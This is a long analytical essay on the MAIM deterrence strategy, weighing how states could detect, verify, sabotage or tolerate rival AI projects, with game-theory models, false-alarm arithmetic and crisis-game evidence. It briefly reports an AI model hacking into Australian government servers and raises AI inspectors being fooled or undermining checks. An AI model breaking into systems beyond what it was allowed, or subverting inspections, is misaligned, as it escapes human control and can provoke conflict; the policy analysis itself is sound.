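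The result depends on several conditions. A finished project must harm B more than a war would. If the harm were only 15, B would never attack and A would go ahead. B must also detect the project in time and be able to stop it, and A must be able to give it up without an unacceptable loss. This last condition fits a secret weapons programme better than AI, which companies build largely to make money. If a government would have to sacrifice economic growth to reassure its rival, its situation is closer to the older theory of preventive war, in which a rising power can provoke an attack even if everyone sees it rising.

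Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 Iraq War, which they attribute to American uncertainty about Iraq's weapons programmes. William Spaniel replied that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it began. *iraq war debate*, a series of posts on the blog Duck of Minerva, contains the broader objection that a rational model can predict a preventive war without being the right explanation of it. Debs and Monteiro answered that American dominance, combined with the attacks of September 11, had made such a war more likely. The dispute matters for AI because better monitoring can prevent only those wars that uncertainty causes.

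### What a rival can see

A large datacentre is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably reveal sites with the computing power of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, which draw at least 10 megawatts. Their cooling equipment stands out because a site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. One program for spotting datacentres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

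| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | Few other buildings, though cryptocurrency mines use electricity in a similar way |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

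These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state might not need the public grid. The sea is a less promising hiding place because, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance that doing them underwater would be extremely difficult. Intelligence agencies could also watch the few makers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

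Chip purchase records can also help reveal a hidden project. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

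A small hidden site is unlikely to win an ongoing race. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 6 percent of the computing power of a leading American developer, which has the equivalent of 1.8 million newer and more powerful chips. It could overtake that developer only with far better algorithms. The same site would be more dangerous if states agreed to freeze frontier AI development, because it could keep advancing after everyone else had stopped. Algorithms also improve, so a site too small to matter today may be large enough to matter in a few years.

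### What a rival cannot see

A state may not need to hide a datacentre, because it can do forbidden work in a known one. Nuclear inspectors can distinguish fuel for power plants from material for weapons by measuring how highly the uranium is enriched. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI datacentre would find no comparable physical trace. From outside, chips that answer customers' questions may look the same as chips that run automated research. A state could also connect a finished model to better tools without putting up a new building.

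The chips also do not have to be in one place. New methods of training over slow connections could let a developer spread the work among many small sites, or even consumer graphics cards. Each site would then be too small for satellites to pick out.

Research on algorithms leaves the fewest traces. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

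### Arnold's objection

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that these gaps undermine MAIM, because a government may miss a rival's breakthrough or act on a false alarm. He identifies four problems, each of which has at least a partial answer.

The most basic problem is that chips, computing power and datacentres are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had needed far less infrastructure than rival American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Scher's work suggests a partial answer. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A developer that wants to push the frontier must therefore test its ideas on large clusters, which rivals can see. But those rivals may not be able to tell such a test from an ordinary training run.

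Arnold also worries about speed. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" would take minutes, hours or days, too little time for any intelligence service to collect evidence, persuade its government and organise sabotage. Detection is more feasible if a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, though confirming that one is under way would use up some of that time.

The number of developers also makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, some with many sites, and several more in Europe. But Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to concentrate on. This advantage will fade as AI takes over research, because AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people, though governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring them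 closely.

Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who can learn how far a rival has got may also be able to steal its methods, so the victim cannot tell monitoring from an attempt to win the race. A state may also spread false information to appear further behind than it is. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START set a precedent for tolerating some surveillance, since they allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means and forbade interference. But those provisions mainly protected satellites and other remote sensors, so they are a weak precedent for hacking into a company's servers.

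### What is an alarm worth?

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a secret project. Monitoring detects 80 percent of real projects and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where there is no project. In 1,000 such cases, 50 rivals have a project and 950 do not. Monitoring flags 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are real.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

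| Situation | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| Original example | 30% |
| Monitoring detects every real project | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 81% |
| The initial chance of a project is 20% | 67% |
| The initial chance of a project is 1% | 7% |
| A second, independent source also raises the alarm | 77% |

Better detection of secret projects barely makes alarms more reliable, because most alarms come from the much larger group of innocent rivals. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, and so does adding a second source of evidence, provided that it is prone to different errors. Electricity records and satellite heat images might share an error, because a cryptocurrency mine could look like a secret AI project in both.

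Successful deterrence makes alarms less trustworthy, because when fewer states start secret projects, a larger share of alarms are false. False alarms also accumulate over the years. If monitors make one independent assessment a year, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, an innocent rival has a 65 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm within ten years.

The more harm a state expects from a rival's superintelligence, the weaker the evidence on which it may attack. In the game with States A and B, B loses 20 if it attacks and 60 if A finishes a project. If an attack is sure to work, B should attack when the chance of a project is above 20/60, or 33 percent. A single alarm leaves the chance just below that. But if B believed it would lose 200 from a finished project, the threshold would be 10 percent. B would then have reason to attack after one alarm, even though seven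 in ten such alarms would be false.

Milder responses need less evidence. If a cyberattack would stop the project and do B only 5 units of harm, it is worthwhile when the chance that the project exists is above about 8 percent. Demanding an explanation would do B almost no harm. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A government could use such a channel to question its rival about an alarm before acting. The rival would deny having a project whether or not it had one, so its answer would help only if it came with evidence.

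### How states could check on each other

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. States must check that declared uses of large numbers of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, but no single method does both well.

| Method | Maturity in late 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Feasible for new chips | Chips that a state has already hidden or smuggled |
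| Checking chips' locations | Feasible, but with known weaknesses | What the chips are doing |
| Inspections | Well tested for other weapons, but not for AI | Undeclared sites, and the purpose of a computation |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Parts exist, but no version that rivals both trust | Older chips and devices that someone has tampered with |
| Confidential AI inspectors | Experimental | Code that nobody submits, and tricks that fool the inspector |
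| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Small, loyal teams |

**Counting and locating chips.** Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the datacentre because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think states could control new chips, but that existing ones would be harder to find.

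Smuggling makes that harder. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. C4ADS found cases of diverted chips in just six months of government records and says its figures almost certainly understate the total.

One remedy is to make chips report where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply received within 10 milliseconds of sending the message must come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such a system is affordable and would generate leads about smuggling. But it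 also finds significant shortcomings. For instance, a smuggler with access to the chip might extract its key and reply from somewhere else. The paper therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead. This method has reached 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

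The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The law would help the United States find chips in China, but it would do little to reassure Beijing because China would learn nothing from it about American datacentres.

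Inspectors could live near a datacentre, watch it through tamper-proof cameras and confirm that idle chips stay switched off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so, which suggests that governments hesitate to demand such inspections even when a treaty allows them.

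**Hardware-enabled guarantees** would show inspectors what a chip is doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a design in which each AI chip comes with a small security processor. The processor could prove what the chip has computed, or block computations that break an agreed rule. Each state would need to be sure that the other had not built in a secret flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the processor together, or that each device could contain one processor from each side and shut down if their outputs differed.

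States would also have to check production for compromised devices. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one if 1,000 were compromised, but only a 0.1 percent chance if just one was. The difference matters because a state would need many compromised chips to train a forbidden model, while a thief might need only one to copy a model out of the system.

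**Confidential AI inspectors.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that could read a developer's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Scher notes that programmers already use AI to look for bugs, and that developers could adapt some of these tools for inspections. States would have to be sure that the AI saw all the relevant code, that nobody could trick it and that it was not trying to undermine the check. Baker and colleagues describe a complementary method, in which a small cluster that both sides trust reruns parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Sensors measure the datacentre's power use to check that the declared work accounts for all its computing. Researchers have not yet solved the problem that a state could try to disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

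Whistleblowers could expose a secret project without any new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. It would work best against large projects, where more people know the secret, and become less useful as AI replaced the staff.

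Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six largely independent layers: security features in chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects this way, but cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

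Using several layers of monitoring catches more secret projects but can also produce more false alarms. Suppose that each of six independent layers detects half of all secret projects and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If a state acts when any one layer raises the alarm, it detects 98 percent of projects but has a 26 percent chance of accusing an innocent rival. If it waits for alarms from at least two layers, it still detects 89 percent, and the chance of a false accusation falls to about 3 percent. If the initial chance that a rival has a secret project is 5 percent, waiting for the second alarm raises the share of accusations that are correct from 16 to 59 percent. An agreement would therefore need to specify how much evidence justifies a response, as well as what inspectors may look at.

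### Can more information make a race more dangerous?

Not knowing how far a rival has progressed can start an unnecessary race. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But in a model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, fierce rivals took greater risks the more they knew about each other's capabilities.

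Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that this result holds only under certain conditions. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The winner's technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance, k, is its research capability minus s. The first state wins with probability

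e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. If m is 2, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time. If m is 10, it wins 88 percent of the time, so it has a much stronger reason to cut corners.

Suppose each state considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the two know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1. Both choose full safety when m is 2, but when m is 10 both choose 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. If m is still 10 but the states learn that one is well ahead, by about 1.1 in capability, the leader can choose full safety and still win 90 percent of the time. The follower is reckless but rarely wins, so the chance of a disaster falls to about 9 percent.

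Revealing a wide gap between the states therefore calms a race, while revealing a narrow one intensifies it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is usually stronger. But when the race is highly decisive, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, in which each state knows only its own. An intelligence recursion could make the AI race highly decisive, since a short lead might grow into a large one. The risk is also greater if even the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, which is plausible for AI because a state can lose control of a system before anyone has won.

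The model leaves out sabotage. In the model, a state that learns it is far behind can only accept this or take more risks, but a real state might attack. The model also deals with information about capability, which verification need not reveal. An inspector could confirm that neither state is running a recursion without telling either how close the other is to superintelligence.

### Why weak security can steady deterrence

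Until reliable inspections exist, states must rely mainly on spying, which weak security makes easier. Suppose China detects 80 percent of secret American projects because American companies protect their information poorly. With the payoffs in the game between A and B, the United States would lose on average by starting one. If better security cut detection to 40 percent, a secret project would be worth 6 on average to the United States (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30). China would know this and might attack without evidence of one, so the United States would be in greater danger even if it had no secret project.

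China probably knows more about American AI development than the United States knows about China's. Arnold describes security at American companies as "shockingly lax" and thinks Chinese companies, which have close ties to their government, are much harder to infiltrate. Chinese developers release many models openly, but these reveal little about what the developers are working on next. If Arnold is right, the threat of sabotage restrains the United States more than it restrains China.

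Weak security is a risky way to reassure a rival because it exposes models to theft. Theft by a rival state narrows the gap between the leaders, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a decisive race is most dangerous when that gap is small. Inspections could reassure rivals without giving them the means to catch up.

The order of these changes therefore matters. If American companies secured their systems before China had another way to check on them, China would be unable to monitor American projects just when it had most reason to worry about them. The United States could reduce that risk by admitting resident inspectors first, which requires less new technology than hardware guarantees. It would want similar access in China, where it has more to learn.

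## Would states carry out their threats, and would the target back down?

A state that can see a rival's AI project and has the means to stop it may still decide not to act. The chance of successful sabotage therefore also depends on how likely the state is to carry out its threat. Suppose a state detects 90 percent of projects, attacks 90 percent of those it detects, and succeeds in 90 percent of its attacks. It then stops about 73 percent of projects, just short of the 75 percent needed to deter racing in the earlier example. The target has to guess how determined the threatening state is, and the threatening state has to guess whether the target would back down or fight back.

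### What an attacker would risk

A threat is credible if the state making it would do better to carry it out than to let the project continue. Let L be what the state loses if the project succeeds, and s the share of that loss that an attack would prevent on average. Let W be the loss from a war and e the chance that the attack starts one. Attacking pays if

sL > eW, or equivalently e < sL / W.

The table sets W at 200 and shows how large a risk of war would still be worth taking.

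| How the state sees its position | L | s | Highest risk of war worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is sure to stop a harmful project | 60 | 100% | 30% |
| The attack works half the time | 60 | 50% | 15% |
| The attack only causes a delay | 60 | 10% | 3% |
| The state's nuclear forces would limit the harm | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Domination would be as bad as war | 200 | 50% | 50% |

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk a missile attack on an American datacentre. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and a missile attack would be a greater provocation. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The current administration also plans for limited nuclear use. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways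 to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of war for policy, on the need for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a conventional war between great powers.

Nuclear weapons also reduce what a state stands to lose by holding back. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Beijing agreed, its situation would be closer to the fourth row of the table, and it would have less reason to attack American datacentres. But Karl Mueller of RAND writes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI. If they feared a disarming strike, even without grounds, their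 situation could be closer to the fifth row.

Nuclear powers occasionally attack each other's territory. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and the conflict escalated quickly but lasted only days. A physical attack on a nuclear power is therefore conceivable, but one war that stayed conventional is weak evidence of how another would unfold.

States take much less risk when they do what other governments already tolerate. They spy on one another's ministries and companies in peacetime, and the victims usually respond with expulsions, indictments or sanctions. No such custom covers missile strikes on civilian datacentres. Wildeford and Delaney argue that for MAIM to work, governments would have to start seeing frontier training runs or large datacentres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attacker would begin with limited cyberattacks. Threats of cyberattack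 are more credible than threats of missile strikes, but the damage is easier to repair.

### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Wildeford and Delaney question whether attacks on AI projects would work reliably, since such attacks are untried and a developer could rebuild or move. If the attacker isn't confident of success, the target may be able to deter the attack by threatening retaliation or by making its datacentres harder to disable.

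David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives technical reasons to doubt that sabotage would work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. AI chips may be even harder to disable all at once, because different organisations run different hardware at different sites. An operator who noticed the damage could switch off the power before a cyberweapon reached the remaining chips. Missiles and drones would also have trouble reaching all the chips.

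If a developer spreads its compute evenly over ten sites and an attack on each site has an 80 percent chance of success, the attacker would disable eight sites on average, but all ten only 11 percent of the time. A leading American developer with 36 times DeepSeek's compute could lose 80 percent of it and still have about seven times as much as DeepSeek.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that states can cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of compute, as all large-scale AI development currently does. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about supply is also relevant, because a developer cannot rebuild quickly if its rivals block deliveries of new chips.

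A delay might be enough in some cases. A rival six months behind could catch up during a six-month interruption, and the third row of the table would then understate the value of attacking. But this works only if the rival can keep its own research going, and a victim that retaliated in kind could leave the gap as wide as before.

### How a threat becomes credible

A verbal threat is weak evidence of resolve, because a bluffing government can say the same things as a resolute one. A costly signal is an action that a bluffer would usually be unwilling to take. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing would carry out its threat. If Beijing gives a speech that it would give whether or not it was bluffing, the estimate should stay at 40 percent. If it does something that a resolute government would always do but a bluffing one would do only 20 percent of the time, the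 estimate should rise to 77 percent.

Some signals burden the state immediately, such as moving forces or imposing sanctions that hurt its own exporters. Others do so only if it backs down. For example, a leader who abandons a public threat may lose support at home.

The ability to sabotage a rival is hard to signal. A state can display a missile in a parade, but if it proves that it has access to a rival's datacentre, the rival can close the gap in its security. The cyber capabilities that would make MAIM safest are therefore the hardest to demonstrate. AI may also make demonstrations less convincing, because a government could dismiss real evidence as fake. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that people with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations,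 raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

A state can also make a threat credible by giving up the option of backing down, for instance through a law or standing orders that require a response. The target can do the same. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States, instead of conceding, could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and hide their progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines and escalation ladders.

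| | Target remains free to stop | Target commits to continue and retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener remains free to back down | They can bargain | The project goes ahead |
| Threatener commits to sabotage | The project stops | Sabotage and retaliation follow |

Each side gains by committing first, as long as the other finds out in time. If both commit before either learns that the other has, they end up in the bottom right-hand cell.

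Abecassis thinks a ladder of small steps might help with the problem of resolve. Rather than stake everything on a single decision, an attacker could show its determination gradually until the target took it seriously. If each step has a 5 percent chance of starting a war, five steps carry a total risk of about 23 percent. But the attacker accepts only 5 percent at a time, and the target can end the danger after any step by stopping its project.

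Small steps can also have the opposite effect. A target that suffers a minor cyberattack may conclude that the attacker is afraid to do more. The target also learns where it is vulnerable. If the attacker then pauses to let it reconsider, the target can use that time to isolate its networks and move chips to other sites. The next cyberattack would then be less likely to work, and the attacker would have to give up or consider missiles.

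### Would the target give way?

The earlier calculations assumed that a state could hold back without embarrassment. A government that stops after a threat may look weak, and Wildeford and Delaney expect critics to portray negotiations on that basis as giving in to blackmail. Let h be the political cost of backing down. If dominance is worth 100, the balance 40, and sabotage adds a cost of 20, as before, the target stops only if the chance of successful sabotage, q, is high enough that

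q > (60 + h) / 80.

If yielding causes no embarrassment (h = 0), the target stops only when the chance of sabotage is above 75 percent. That threshold rises to about 88 percent if h is 10. If h is 20, even near-certain sabotage would not make the target stop, because the embarrassment of yielding cancels out all the added harm of being sabotaged.

Public threats are therefore more credible, because the leader who makes them would suffer for abandoning them, but they also raise h for the target. Private bargaining can reduce this problem. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union publicly withdrew its missiles from Cuba, while President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. An American president could similarly present a halt as one half of an agreement with China.

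Domestic politics might push the United States either way. Donald Trump and some of his key allies have opposed drastic curbs on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so agreeing to a Chinese demand would mean a public reversal. But other politicians already want limits. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) mentions a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development. Such pressure might make it easier for a president to stop. Wildeford and Delaney worry that anti-war feeling could even push the United States into a settlement it should refuse.

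Because private companies do most AI development, a government can also continue a race by not intervening. Abecassis suggests that leaders may let companies continue because they fear that any interference would spoil their chance of winning. He expects neither the United States nor China to accept possibly being inferior, which makes both less likely to back down.

### Who would get the blame?

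On attribution, Wildeford and Delaney object that advanced AI could imitate another country's communication patterns, coding style and usual methods of attack. An AI system might also attack without an order from any government. In *US v China*, a 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert gives the example of an OpenAI model that hacked into Australian government servers. If it had entered a Chinese military network instead, Beijing might not have believed that Washington was uninvolved.

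Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that expects sabotage will be deterred no matter who would carry it out. Uncertainty about the culprit can even make the threat more credible, because an attacker that expects to escape blame runs less risk of war. Mueller lists retaliation as one way for a state to prevent attacks on its AI projects, but a state cannot retaliate for covert sabotage if it doesn't know whom to punish.

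Anonymous sabotage may shift the risk of retaliation to another country, however. Russia could sabotage an American project and leave China under suspicion. If the United States were 80 percent sure that China was responsible and retaliated, it would have a one in five chance of hitting the wrong country. China would have no easy way to prove its innocence and might take the retaliation for an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in their reply how anonymous sabotage can deter a project, but the danger of retaliation against the wrong country remains.

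### Is MAIM coercion?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that MAIM is coercive and invites premature attack. Nuclear deterrence lets a rival carry on as before as long as it doesn't launch its missiles, but MAIM may require a government to stop companies from doing legal and profitable work. Strategists call demanding such a change compellence, and usually consider it harder than deterrence because the target has to give way visibly. Mazarr has since proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to what he calls "threats of preventative war".

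One objection to deterrence is that it could lead to premature attacks. A state must act before a project succeeds, so it has reason to attack while it is still unsure whether the project is dangerous.

MAIM's defenders see the coercion as an attempt to preserve the balance. They regard an intelligence recursion as a "bid for dominance", so they think the state that starts one is upsetting the balance. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that states can refine their red lines over time through official and unofficial talks about which projects alarm each of them most. On premature attack, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frightened states might strike anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder and inspections would give them milder options.

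The defence against the charge of coercion is more persuasive if states announce a line before anyone gets near it. AI already completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research work largely on its own, so a demand to stop might soon apply to work under way. The reply to the objection about premature attack holds as long as states respond early with a question or a limited cyberattack. It is much weaker if those measures fail and a state must decide quickly whether to use missiles.

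### What crisis games suggest

Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept working at a slower pace. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development. This resembles the equilibrium in Root's model, in which each country sabotages its rival whatever the rival does.

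Abecassis acknowledges that this is a limited sample. Even after ten independent games without a halt, the true chance of a halt could be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Games with the same rules are not really independent, since they share the designers' assumptions about how well sabotage works. The players also have no real country to lose. Because sabotage was common in these games, they are better evidence of what happens when deterrence fails than of whether a clear threat could have prevented the race.

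A moderator's judgement can also shape the result. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes another game, *Intelligence Rising*, played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the most advanced chip factories. That is plausible, but it was the moderator's judgement, and the players' decisions did not provide independent evidence for it.

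RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises simulate a meeting of senior officials on the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, "Two Moonshots", and RAND has used the same format for another, "Robot Insurgency". Each presents participants with an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the participants recommend an American response. Such a meeting can reveal disagreements and options that planners have overlooked. It cannot show how China would interpret the response, because the format simulates only the American side.

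### A false alarm over a Chinese ship

CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the spring, during the war with Iran, because of an error made with AI. An intelligence report had described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

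Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's story, reports that an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write up the result as a normal intelligence report, and the military circulated it. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials discovered the error.

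CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. One source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required many further decisions, starting with how the crew and Beijing responded to the boarding, and China might only have protested.

The incident was a false alarm. China had not tried to send a signal that the Americans could misread, and the incident did not involve a threat against an AI project. It still bears on MAIM, because a similar mistake could lead a state to sabotage a harmless datacentre. The analyst had put the finding into the usual format, so it looked like ordinary intelligence, and officials learned only at the last moment that a chatbot had helped to produce it. They caught the mistake in time, but they might have had less opportunity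 to do so before a covert cyberattack, which a small team can prepare without aircraft or a boarding party.

Feng (2026) quotes two Chinese analysts on possible remedies in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, stressed the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and said these need not involve sharing algorithms or military models.

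### What governments have said and done

The United States and China have started to discuss such risks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the month the two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI-related incidents.

A week before the state dinner for Xi, American and Chinese security experts published more ambitious proposals. They warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, and that Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (Baptista and Chen, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The experts want red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential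 cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). The proposals build on a principle that Joe Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026).

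Human control over cyberattacks would also make deliberate threats easier to interpret. If each government trusted the other to follow a rule requiring such control, the victim of a major cyberattack could assume that someone had ordered it and use a hotline to ask who. But a state that relied on covert sabotage would have reason to lie, so the hotline would be more useful for explaining accidents than for identifying saboteurs.

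None of these statements threatens a rival's AI development. In their TIME article, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that for MAIM to work, the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects. The 2018 American warning about nuclear retaliation could undermine MAIM by discouraging China from carrying out the cyberattacks on which it depends.

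## Would a power that is falling behind attack first?

A state that expects to be much weaker than a rival in a few years may attack the rival's AI programme even if the rival has crossed no red line. It may prefer to fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning, rather than depend on the rival's goodwill later.

### Why rational states fight

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer damage worth 0.1 whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 0.4. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions. If leaders fight, there must therefore be some reason they failed to reach one.

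He found two main reasons. The first is that a state knows more than its rival about its own forces and determination, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney mentions a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over a parade more than once to make its air force look bigger. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other.

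Suppose the two states divide a prize of 1 in every period, and one of them is about to fall far behind. A war now would settle the division for good and be worth 0.4 per period to the declining state. Without a war, the rival can offer it at most the whole prize of 1 today, and will soon be strong enough to leave it with nothing.

If one later period is at stake, war is worth 0.8 in total and the declining state accepts the offer. If two later periods are at stake, war is worth 1.2 and the declining state fights. The rival would gladly promise the declining state a little over 0.1 in each later period, which would be enough to prevent the war. But once the rival is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and both states know this.

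Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the state that gains from it is "certain to want to renege". The same mechanism can make states fight over anything that is a source of power. If China accepted a limit on its AI chips, for example, it would be weaker in the next round of bargaining, when the United States could demand a lower limit. Separately, Powell writes that a state may attack because eliminating a threat looks cheaper than deterring it indefinitely.

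The example can be put into a formula. Let w be what war is worth to the declining state in each period, v what it can expect in each later period if it keeps the peace, and n the number of later periods. Even if the rival offers everything today, war pays if

(n + 1)w > 1 + nv.

In the table, a state that escapes the shift in power keeps half of each later prize.

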